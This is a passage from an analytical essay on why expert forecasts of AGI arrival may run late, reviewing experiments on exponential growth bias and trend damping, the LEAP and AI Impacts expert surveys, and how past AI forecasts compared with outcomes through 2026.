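Knowing about the bias does little to prevent it. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) also asked the students who had estimated case numbers how they thought other participants had done. The students, most commonly in law, medicine and architecture, took part when the news was full of warnings about exponential spread. In the fast version, 83% of those who saw daily rates and 91% of those who saw doubling times believed that most other participants had guessed too low. Most students in both groups had guessed too low themselves.

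They did even worse when the growth rate changed. Schonger and Sele asked how many cases the country would avoid by slowing the epidemic from the fast rate to the slow one. The right answer was about 985,000, but the median answer was 8,600 among students who saw daily rates and 82,000 among those who saw doubling times. Students who answered this question first tended to give a number far below the difference between their own later estimates for the two rates. A forecaster could make the same mistake about AI by noticing that METR's doubling time has shortened but underestimating how much further models will get as a result. When asked how many days the country would gain, however, the two groups gave median answers of 60 and 50, and the right answer was 50.

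Schonger and Sele asked for intuitive answers, but the bias can persist even when people have a calculator. Königsheim and colleagues kept a scientific calculator available throughout their experiment, in which participants chose between a payment in one month and a larger one in seven months. Participants saw the later payment either as a sum of money or only as a monthly interest rate. When they had to work out the compounding themselves, 46% required a higher rate to wait than when they saw the sum, and using the calculator didn't reduce the bias. Levy and Tasoff found that accuracy was unrelated to education.

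Breaking the problem into steps seems to work better. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans, run in the second half of March 2020. In the first, people guessed the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. In the second study, a three-sentence warning about the bias partly corrected such guesses.

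In the third experiment, all participants learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, then predicted the number 15 days later. Some estimated the final number directly. Others first estimated the number at each three-day step, and their final estimates were 173% higher. A forecaster does roughly the same when she counts the doublings between today's time horizon and the one she thinks AGI requires. Counting them leaves little room for exponential growth bias, but a researcher who quickly gives a date in the middle of a long questionnaire might answer much like the students.

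Lammers and colleagues also found that conservatives underestimated the virus's growth more than liberals did, which they connect to President Trump's remarks playing it down. People's estimates of a real trend evidently depend on what they believe about the subject as well as on how well they calculate compound growth. Someone who thinks AI is overhyped could therefore underestimate its growth and still answer a compound-interest question correctly.

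### Logarithmic charts

AI researchers often see trends as straight lines on logarithmic charts. If people are good at extending straight lines, these charts should remove much of the bias.

Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, tested this in April 2020 with 122 volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer saw 20 charts of the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and estimated the number of cases on day 30. The charts had either a linear or a logarithmic scale, and the vertical axis ran either to 1,000, which suited the data, or to 10,000, which made an early outbreak look nearly flat on a linear chart.

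When average growth was 31% a day, estimates from the logarithmic charts were close to correct, and those from the linear charts were much too low. At 34%, estimates from the logarithmic charts were still more accurate. At 36% to 38%, people underestimated growth on every type of chart and did especially badly on linear charts with the tall axis. A logarithmic scale therefore helps but does not reliably eliminate the bias, and it helped least when growth was fastest.

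Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, found that a logarithmic scale helped people predict how an outbreak would develop but made charts harder to read. They showed 95 students in Vilnius made-up Covid-19 data for three countries, on either a logarithmic or a linear scale. When asked which of two outbreaks a third would come to resemble, 96% chose correctly from the logarithmic chart and 60% from the linear one. When asked to read off the number of cases on a given day, 42% were right with the logarithmic chart and 86% with the linear one. Many read a point halfway between 100 and 1,000 on the logarithmic chart as about 500, when it meant about 300.

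The students also predicted the number of cases for the third country. Those with the linear chart guessed too low, and those with the logarithmic chart guessed too high. The usual bias can therefore reverse on the kind of chart that AI forecasters prefer. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues mention two earlier studies with the same result, but in one of them it appeared only when the data had no noise, so the reversal may not apply to data as noisy as METR's measurements. Still, people who misread exponential charts don't always predict dates that are too late.

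### What the tests show about experts

About half of the Vilnius students were studying computer science, and the rest were studying foreign languages. The computer science students are closer to AI researchers than most participants in these experiments are. Before any teaching, Melnik-Leroy and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups, although the computer science students were more confident. Each condition had so few students that the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

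The computer scientists did learn faster. After a two-slide lesson, the proportion who could read the logarithmic scale correctly rose from 35% to 89% among the computer scientists and from 50% to 58% among the language students. On the linear chart, where the correct prediction was 640 cases, the computer scientists' average prediction rose from 414 to 615, and the language students' from 282 to 406. Mathematical training seems to make the bias easier to correct, even if it doesn't prevent it.

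The most direct evidence on experts comes from economics. Christandl and Fetchenhauer (2009), in *How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth*, ran four experiments in which laypeople and experts estimated the cumulative effect of annual growth. Both groups clearly underestimated it when growth was above 1% a year, though the experts underestimated it less. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes some of their figures in *Pessimistic Bias Strikes Again?* Growth of 5% a year over 25 years adds up to 238.64%, and about nine in ten participants guessed too low. Only 10–15% gave an answer between half and twice the true value.

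Economists work with growth rates professionally and still made this error, which is a good reason not to assume that AI researchers are immune. But we don't know how biased AI researchers are, because none of these experiments tested them, and the economists' smaller error may not carry over to another profession and a much faster trend. We also can't infer from a late AGI date that the person who gave it would do badly on such a test, because someone who believes in bottlenecks would give a late date too. Settling this would take an experiment that tests how researchers extrapolate growth and asks the same researchers for their AGI dates.

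### Trend damping

People also underestimate trends that don't compound. When asked to extend a straight line on a chart, they tend to forecast values below the line if it is rising and above it if it is falling.

*Trend Damping* (Harvey and Reimers, 2013) compared three explanations for this. The traditional one is that people start from the last data point and adjust too little for the trend. The second is that damping is an artefact of showing each person many charts, because people drift towards the average of the trends they have just seen. The third is that people have learned from life that growth usually weakens, as when a population outgrows its food supply, and expect the trend on the chart to do the same.

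In all three of Harvey and Reimers' experiments, participants saw 50 points of a company's results and marked where they expected the next eight to fall. The first experiment had usable data from 662 people, who each saw 20 charts. Their forecasts were too low for most of the steeper curves but too high for curves that were already levelling off. Adjusting too little from the last point can't explain the high forecasts, because these people had moved too far from it. People also gave higher forecasts for the same curve when the other charts in their session were steeper, as the second account predicts. In the second experiment, which used straight lines, the 243 participants similarly underestimated steep lines and overestimated shallow ones, even though they could earn bonuses for accuracy.

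In the third experiment, Harvey and Reimers gave each person only one chart, so other charts couldn't influence the answer. The 965 participants they analysed still damped straight and accelerating trends and overestimated levelling ones, though more weakly. The mixture of charts therefore couldn't be the whole cause, and Harvey and Reimers concluded that people adapt to the growth they normally encounter, damping steeper trends and exaggerating shallower ones.

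This is a reasonable conclusion, but they reached it mostly by eliminating the alternatives. They didn't measure what trends their participants had encountered in life. The closest thing to a direct test is a 1983 study by Keren, which Harvey and Reimers describe. Keren asked people in Canada and Israel to forecast food prices from four years of exponentially rising figures. Both groups damped the trend, but the Israelis, who had lived through much higher inflation, damped it far less.

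However, not every low forecast reflects experience. Reimers and Harvey (2022), in *Bars, lines and points*, ran four experiments with more than 4,000 people and found that bar charts led to lower forecasts than lines or points showing the same data. A trend is no more likely to weaken when it is drawn as bars, so this part of the error comes from how people look at charts.

Trend damping doesn't fit either explanation of late AGI dates well. A researcher who damps METR's trend may understand compounding and have no particular obstacle in mind. She may just expect AI to behave like most other things that grow, and whether that is a mistake depends on how often comparable trends have weakened. The noise in METR's measurements would probably make her damp the trend more, since Harvey and Reimers found more damping when the data were noisier.

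If experience matters as much as Keren's comparison suggests, people who have spent years watching AI improve quickly should damp growth less than people who haven't. That could partly explain why Field and colleagues found staff at the frontier laboratories less sceptical of explosive growth than academics, although there are other explanations. It is harder to say how far damping could move an AGI date, because Harvey and Reimers' participants forecast eight points beyond a series of 50, while a forecaster who extends METR's series to 2050 must forecast 24 years ahead from seven years of data.

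## What experts say and the reasons they give

Without such an experiment, the closest thing to direct evidence is what researchers say in surveys. LEAP asks its panel for reasons as well as numerical forecasts, which is useful because a forecaster who overlooked a trend should give different reasons from one who studied it and rejected it, even if both predict 2050.

### How LEAP works

The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP, an expert panel on AI, in June 2025 and surveys it about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's design and the results of the first three surveys, called waves. At that point the panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answered the same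 questions.

Each survey wave has five or six questions. For each question, panellists see any available historical figures, make a forecast and explain it in writing. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. Experts earn up to $2,000 a year for taking part. The institute also awards prizes for accuracy, using a scoring rule under which people do best by reporting what they believe. The AI Impacts surveys offer no such prizes.

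The panel is distinguished but self-selected. Of the roughly 4,000 people on the institute's recruiting lists, 280, or 7%, completed at least one of the first three surveys. Among first-wave respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which worry about advanced AI is common, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. These imbalances probably push the dates in opposite directions. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to match the people they had invited, and the results barely changed. But weighting can only correct for characteristics that the institute recorded. Experts who think forecasting AGI is a waste of time probably ignored the invitation, and the institute couldn't identify them from their age or field.

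The professional groups on the LEAP panel hardly disagree with one another. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of expert groups on each question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. This counts against the idea that economists are sceptical because they don't follow the technology, or that industry staff are optimistic because they see it up close. It also fits poorly with the contrast Field and colleagues found between academics and staff at the frontier laboratories. However, only 20 of the panel's 76 industry experts worked for one of the five best-known AI companies, so a difference between those companies and everyone else could easily go undetected.

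### A median of 2050 and the doubt around it

The AGI dates come from Wave 8, in spring 2026. LEAP's definition compares AI with the 90th-percentile professional of 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as people get better at their jobs by using AI. AI also has to outperform that professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that outperformed nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants still wouldn't count as AGI if it couldn't do the same for schoolteachers.

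A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary describes the event differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This description sets a higher standard of human performance but doesn't require success in every occupation.

The median expert's date of 2050 assumes AGI arrives this century, which she thought 80% likely. If it does, she gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Her overall chances are therefore roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If her overall chance rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057.

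So an expert who "says 2050" also thinks there is about a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039. But even her early quartile is about a decade after 2028 to 2030, when the earlier calculation had models reaching a year-long time horizon.

Murphy and colleagues measured how much of the variation in LEAP forecasts is doubt of this kind and how much is disagreement. On many questions, panellists gave a median and the values they thought reality had a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. Murphy and colleagues fitted a full probability distribution to each person's numbers, pooled the distributions, and split the variance of the pool:

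total variance = variance of the forecasters' means + average of the forecasters' own variances

The first term on the right measures how much the experts disagree with each other, and the second measures how unsure each of them is. Over the first three waves, disagreement between forecasters accounted for 51% of the variation, and individual forecasters' uncertainty accounted for the other 49%. One question was about the share of American working hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030. The middle half of experts gave medians between 9% and 30%, and a typical expert's own middle range was almost as wide, from 9% to 28%.

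These figures don't cover the AGI question, which came later, and the split could be different there. If it is similar, only about half the variation in dates comes from disagreement between experts, which is the part that bias or bottlenecks would have to explain. The rest is uncertainty that individual experts already admit to. That kind of uncertainty made up a smaller share of the variation in the public's forecasts, at 37%.

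### Whether sceptics overlook the trends

Panellists wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three waves, including over 600,000 from the experts and superforecasters. In the passages and summaries that Murphy and colleagues published, sceptics often mention the trends and then reject them.

Panellists gave both explanations when asked about AI's impact on society by 2040. One who expected an exceptionally large impact wrote that "people fundamentally don't think in exponentials". Another, who expected a much smaller impact, wrote that the highest levels would require sustained exponential growth, which was unlikely because growth in nature, such as that of bacteria, follows an S-curve.

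Optimists and sceptics both use S-curves to support their forecasts. When LEAP asked how well AI would do on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, one optimist expected gains to speed up until scores reached about 50%, because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve. Sceptics commonly said that the fastest progress was over and that the curve was beginning to flatten. The best score at the time was 19%. A logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling, so for the fastest progress to be over at 19%, the ceiling would have to be below 38%. A sceptic could have believed that, but would have needed a reason other than the shape of the curve to think that models would never solve more than about a third of the problems.

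On self-driving taxis, optimists pointed out that Waymo, the largest American operator, was more than doubling in size every year. Sceptics replied that the technology needs a lot of adjustment for each region, even for individual junctions, so success in Phoenix doesn't carry over easily to New York. This is a much better argument than a general appeal to S-curves, because the sceptics accepted the growth, named an obstacle and explained how it would slow expansion.

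Sometimes the two sides disagreed because they extrapolated from different histories, not because either had misjudged compound growth. LEAP asked whether AI would help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems, only one of which had been solved in 25 years. In the summer of 2025, many of those who thought it likely cited AI's rapid gains on mathematics tests and mostly didn't discuss human mathematicians' slow progress on the problems. Many of those who thought it unlikely started from that slow progress.

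Other experts relied on impressions. One wrote that progress in the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release didn't justify expecting rapid progress over the next five. Another thought the last three years had been "qualitatively immense" and expected highly autonomous systems within five years. Neither cited a measurement, so Schrittwieser's complaint about people who judge AI by their impressions seems fair here, but it applies to the optimist as well.

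Many of the reasons sceptics give are bottlenecks, including energy, the cost of computing power, training data, regulation and the need for a different kind of model. One expert expected thousands of unnoticed bottlenecks to become visible only once AI had sped up everything around them. Others mainly distrusted the people making forecasts, and listed confident predictions by Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive that hadn't come true.

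Sceptics who said only that exponential growth never lasts were closer to trend damping than to naming a bottleneck.

There are several reasons not to conclude from all this that LEAP's sceptics are free of bias:

- Murphy and colleagues describe arguments as coming from "many" or "several" forecasters and give few counts, so it isn't clear what share of sceptics named a specific obstacle.
- LEAP puts historical data in front of its panellists, which makes it a poor place to look for people who overlook trends. Somebody who gives a date off the cuff in an interview gets no such reminder.
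- Writing sensibly about exponential growth doesn't show that a person can estimate it. Most of Schonger and Sele's students knew that other people guess too low, and still guessed too low themselves.
- A forecaster may choose a number by instinct and then look for arguments. LEAP also gives prizes for the best written rationales, which rewards a good argument whether or not it influenced the forecast.

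Experts' forecasts are only loosely connected to their reasons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which reports on Wave 4, forecasters who agreed on the direction of AI's effects disagreed deeply about why. Some thought high valuations and the rush to build data centres were signs of a bubble. Others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenues dramatically without adding staff.

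### Limitations they expect to remain

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked LEAP's panellists about obstacles directly. In an early survey, panellists listed AI's cognitive limitations in their own words, and the institute turned the most common answers into a forecasting question. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the results from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, surveyed between 18 August and 15 September 2025. Panellists predicted what percentage of LEAP's experts would agree, at the end of 2030, that each of these limitations was a serious one for the best AI systems.

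| Limitation | Median expert's prediction | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognition and continual learning | 55% | 30–70% |
| Ability to generalise | 50% | 25–60% |
| Embodiment (acting in the physical world) | 50% | 30–75% |
| Hallucination (stating false things as fact) | 35% | 20–60% |
| Shallow reasoning | 30% | 20–57% |
| Collaboration between AI systems | 30% | 10–40% |
| Long-term memory | 20% | 10–40% |

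These figures are predicted shares of a panel, not probabilities that a limitation will persist. The median expert expected 55% of the panel to still call metacognition a serious limitation in 2030.

Metacognition is awareness of one's own knowledge and its gaps. Panellists wrote that models don't detect the gaps in their own knowledge, so they can't reliably correct themselves, defer to someone better informed, or guide their own learning. Many called this the core unsolved problem, and few expected it to be solved by 2030. One said they had no idea how to fix it with reinforcement learning. By contrast, most panellists agreed that engineers could solve the problem of memory, and disagreed mainly about how soon and how completely.

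The panellists disagreed mainly about remedies. Those who expected the limitations to fade thought that more computing power, larger models and more data would deal with most of them. Those who expected the limitations to last often described them as interlinked and said that overcoming them would take entirely new architectures. A forecaster can't settle this by extending a trend in computing power, because the panellists disagreed about what more computing power would achieve.

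It is also unclear how much these answers can explain a date of 2050. Embodiment is joint second on the list, but LEAP's definition of AGI covers only non-physical tasks, so limits in robotics couldn't delay AGI directly. The question also stops at 2030. A date of 2050 depends on how long metacognition or generalisation will take to fix once researchers are working on it, which the survey didn't ask.

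Optimists also name obstacles. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, interviewed experts about what still stands between current systems and AI that could automate most cognitive work. In its October 2025 summary, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, AISI says it mostly chose people who think scaling up language models will be enough to produce AGI, because it wanted to study barriers to AGI in the fairly near future. It warns against treating their answers as the full range of expert opinion.

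Even these interviewees thought current models fell short in important ways. AISI's report lists eight limitations, including:

- weak performance where nobody can easily check the answer, as with business strategy or matters of taste
- difficulty with tasks that take people a long time
- trouble in messy environments, such as a vending business that Anthropic had its model Claude run, which failed to make a profit
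- unreliability, since small errors add up over many steps
- poor learning on the job
- a lack of original insight

Most of the interviewees agreed that AI's failure to produce original, scientifically valuable ideas was a major shortcoming. Some thought AGI impossible without continual learning, which LEAP's experts also put at the top of their list. People who expect AGI early and people who expect it late therefore recognise some of the same obstacles but disagree about how hard they will be to overcome. Task length has already become less of an obstacle. AISI wrote that people still outperformed AI on tasks longer than a few hours, but by November 2026 the reported time horizon was about a working week.

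A broader sample was much more sceptical about scaling. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is good evidence that many researchers believe in a bottleneck. It is weaker evidence about dates, because a new approach could arrive next year or in thirty years, and AI companies have been changing their methods as well as scaling them. For example, reasoning training has grown since 2024, and respondents might reasonably disagree about whether it counts as a "current approach".

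### How wording changes the answer

The AI Impacts surveys show how much a forecast date can depend on how the question is asked. Respondents are randomly assigned to one of two questions. Some estimate how many years it will take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others estimate how likely it is within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. The second group's answers produce a later curve than the first group's, although the two curves would match if researchers had settled views.

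In the epidemic experiments, students likewise misjudged case numbers far more than waiting times. Judging what AI will be able to do after a fixed period is more like estimating case numbers, so exponential growth bias would produce a gap in the direction AI Impacts found. Other habits, such as a reluctance to give high probabilities to dramatic events, could also produce it, so this is only weak evidence for the bias explanation.

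The gap between "all tasks" and "all occupations" is much larger. It was 56 years in the newest round and 69 in the 2023 round, when the medians were 2047 and 2116. Different people answer the two versions, so no one is contradicting herself, but they are assigned at random, so the two groups probably don't hold beliefs half a century apart. One possible cause is that researchers who get the occupations version are first asked to give dates for several particular jobs, including one they expect to be among the last automated. They then have a very hard case in mind when they reach the question about all occupations, while someone considering "every task" in the abstract may not think of one.

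Even the smaller of these gaps is more than twice the gap between LEAP's 2050 and Kokotajlo's mid-2029. This suggests that many researchers have no settled date in mind and work one out when asked, starting from whatever the question brings to mind. That is a problem for both explanations, because each assumes that a bias or a bottleneck has produced a fairly stable belief. Sarma and colleagues likewise list framing, anchoring on suggested values and selection of respondents among the weaknesses of expert surveys.

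LEAP's questions are worded more carefully, but the survey still has this problem. In Wave 1, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, develops new cures for cancer on its own and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The original report said the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. The pseudonymous blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the survey had instead asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best match for actual progress.

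The two numbers can be far apart. To adapt one of titotal's examples, suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The share she should predict is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

If she held the same view of the panel but answered 23%, she would be giving rapid progress only about a 4% chance. Busy panellists probably did not do this calculation. The question ran to three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread it. titotal concludes that nobody can be sure what the answers mean, which seems right.

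The institute corrected its report, which now says the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It defended asking about the panel's verdict, arguing that a direct question about the speed of progress would have no agreed answer in 2030, so it couldn't score the forecasts. It also said the mistake didn't affect the report's five main findings, and titotal agrees that the criticism doesn't invalidate the rest of the report.

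A commenter on titotal's post separately objected that even the slow scenario has household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers by the end of 2030, which many people would call fast. Because this was the slowest option, panellists may have adjusted their idea of normal progress upwards. One of the report's authors replied that some respondents had thought the opposite, that the slow scenario had already happened. If experts disagree that much about what AI can do today, some of the gap between their AGI dates probably comes from that disagreement rather than from how fast they expect progress to be.

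The AGI question in Wave 8 has a milder version of the fault that titotal found. It does ask for a probability, but the event is that more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. An expert who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks her colleagues will take five years to agree that it exists should answer 2045. Her date would be later partly because of her beliefs about other experts, which have nothing to do with exponential growth or obstacles to building AGI.

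### How far expectations have moved

LEAP has twice asked its panel what level AI will have reached by 2040 on the "technological Richter scale", first in the summer of 2025 and again about nine months later, in Wave 8. Panellists answered with probabilities. The scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, ranks inventions by their effect on society, up to level 10. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9, while level 10 is for changes as large as the rise of humans.

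| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The Forecasting Research Institute based its comparison of experts and superforecasters on the 264 who answered both times. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. These beliefs look steadier than the AI Impacts dates, perhaps because the wording stayed the same. Still, the share of experts whose most likely outcome was "technology of the century", the same level as electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice moved up from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

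By spring 2026, experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of reaching at least level 9 by 2040. The median expert's answers imply a much lower chance of AGI by 2039, roughly 20%, although this compares an average with a median. Some experts evidently think that AI could matter as much as agriculture without outperforming professionals in every occupation, so a late AGI date doesn't always mean that an expert expects little from AI.

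Revisions can also be a sign of bias. If forecasters have allowed for everything they could foresee, their revisions should average out to zero over time. If their forecasts keep moving the same way, they were probably underestimating something. A single upward revision in LEAP is weak evidence of this. AI Impacts has a longer record, and its median for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024.

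Sarma and colleagues describe a consistent shift towards earlier dates, starting from a survey published in 2016 in which Müller and Bostrom found about a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by mid-century. But LEAP's median, a decade later, is also around mid-century, though its definition may well be harder to meet. The recent revisions are consistent with forecasters underestimating exponential growth, but also with forecasters reacting sensibly to an acceleration that few had predicted, since METR's doubling time shortened over the same years.

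## Forecasts checked against outcomes

Comparing forecasts with outcomes can show whether they were wrong, which later revisions can't. Several groups have made dated predictions about AI since 2016, and many of those dates have now passed. Most of the forecasters underestimated progress. The reason is harder to determine, because someone who misjudges growth can give the same low estimate as someone who expects an obstacle that never appears.

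### Forecasts from 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

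| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

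The tournament had 169 participants. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but another account gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The difference hardly matters here, because the experts came from several fields and only some of them specialized in AI.

The same improvement in language models probably led to all four outcomes, so together they are closer to one big surprise than to four. If the outcomes were independent, all four would happen about once in 32,000 tries at the superforecasters' probabilities, and about once in 500 at the experts'.

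By contrast, the same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did. A general inability to foresee fast growth would have made these forecasts too low as well, so the cause of the errors in the AI forecasts was probably more specific to AI.

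Individual forecasters and group medians also failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. Individuals didn't beat an algorithm that assumed nothing would change, either. Both algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Their success is therefore weak evidence about trends that double every few months, and it gives little support to Schrittwieser's advice to trust straight lines over experts.

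Professional forecasters had already underestimated AI progress on two of these benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, in a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran in mid-2021. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they guessed too low again in his follow-up contest for 2023, and AI experts were further off. In the tournament the experts had done better than the superforecasters, so neither group has a clear advantage.

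Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* checks AI researchers' predictions, collected in surveys by AI Impacts, for 32 milestones such as writing a high school history essay or winning at poker. The researchers surveyed in 2016 had placed six milestones too early and six too late, and they were rarely off by much. In 2022 AI Impacts asked a mostly new group the same questions. By the time Alexander wrote, nine milestones had arrived earlier than that group's median dates and none later. The group had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early.

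Some of the nine milestones had been reached before the survey. A poker program beat a World Series champion in 2019, but the researchers surveyed in 2022 expected that milestone in 2027. Researchers who make this mistake either don't know what AI can already do or assume that the question must mean something harder. They aren't misjudging growth, because there is nothing left to extrapolate. To test whether they assumed a harder question, Alexander looks at five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey and that nobody could have taken for trick questions. The researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years.

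His explanation is that people choose a waiting time that sounds reasonable: a few years for an easy task, five to ten for a moderate one, about fifty for a very hard one. They would then give roughly the same waiting time whenever they were asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical milestone date moved later by three years. It would not have moved if researchers had fixed dates in mind, and would have moved by six years if they had fixed waiting times in mind, so their answers seem to fall halfway between the two.

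This habit could produce late forecasts even if experts neither misjudged growth nor expected an obstacle. It fits the AGI dates less well. The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, so the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 38. The date has since moved much earlier.

### Coding and mathematics

The LEAP panellists' forecasts are more recent, but two of them already look far too low. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published these forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%.

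This miss is smaller than it sounds. A reader commenting on the institute's summary pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so the median expert in effect predicted two correct solutions and GPT-5.2 produced five. When LEAP asked the question, the top four models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 added only two to that total. A model that happened to suit a couple of the problems could account for much of the difference between the forecast and the result.

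The mathematics forecasts were further off. When LEAP asked about FrontierMath in 2025, 23% of the experts expected AI to saturate it by the end of 2030. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose from 19% when the question was asked to 40.7% at the end of that year. In September 2026, QbitAI's article *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. The minority who expected saturation by the end of 2030 appear to have been right, more than four years before that date, though LEAP's question may depend on a different set of the problems.

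LEAP's experts also forecast when AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help solve one. The median expert put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (Murphy et al.). Experts disagreed widely, and a quarter of them put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. OpenAI also released a version in Lean, software that checks every logical step of a proof written as code.

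OpenAI's claim is only partly verified. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in October a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI* explains that the proof adds an external force designed to make the equations break down, but mathematicians mainly wanted to know whether they can break down without one.

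Two more claims followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, developed with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down without an external force.

Globes, citing Bloomberg, reports that at least four mathematicians have successfully run the Lean check on the Riemann proof. The number theorist James Maynard was 98 or 99% confident in it, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026). But Lean only confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. Somebody still has to confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis, and nobody outside the two teams had reported doing that for either proof. The second proof also depends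 on an unreleased numerical certificate.

OpenAI has made progress on a third prize problem. On 10 November, a committee of five physicists convened by the company accepted its model's proof of the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematics behind particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* notes that the proof doesn't address the second half, which the physicist Edward Witten guesses is still "pretty far off."

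If mathematicians accept any of the complete proofs, AI will have done by 2026 what the median expert thought only 10% likely by 2027. One event with a 10% chance wouldn't by itself show that the experts reasoned badly. Small changes in the question also matter a great deal. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) has a median forecast of December 2035 from only 17 forecasters, but it requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis himself, so his proof would probably satisfy LEAP's question but not Metaculus'.

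### How the optimists did

Schrittwieser predicted that models would work alone for an eight-hour day by mid-2026, but he didn't specify a success rate. His prediction was too cautious at 50% success and too optimistic at 80%, where the best model in May managed only 3.1 hours. Working alone for a day arguably requires a success rate above 50%. His next prediction is that a model will match human experts in many industries by the end of 2026.

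*AI 2027* predicted faster progress for 2025 than occurred. The AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for that year and estimated that progress on the measurable ones was very roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event the scenario places two years after its publication would happen about three years after it.

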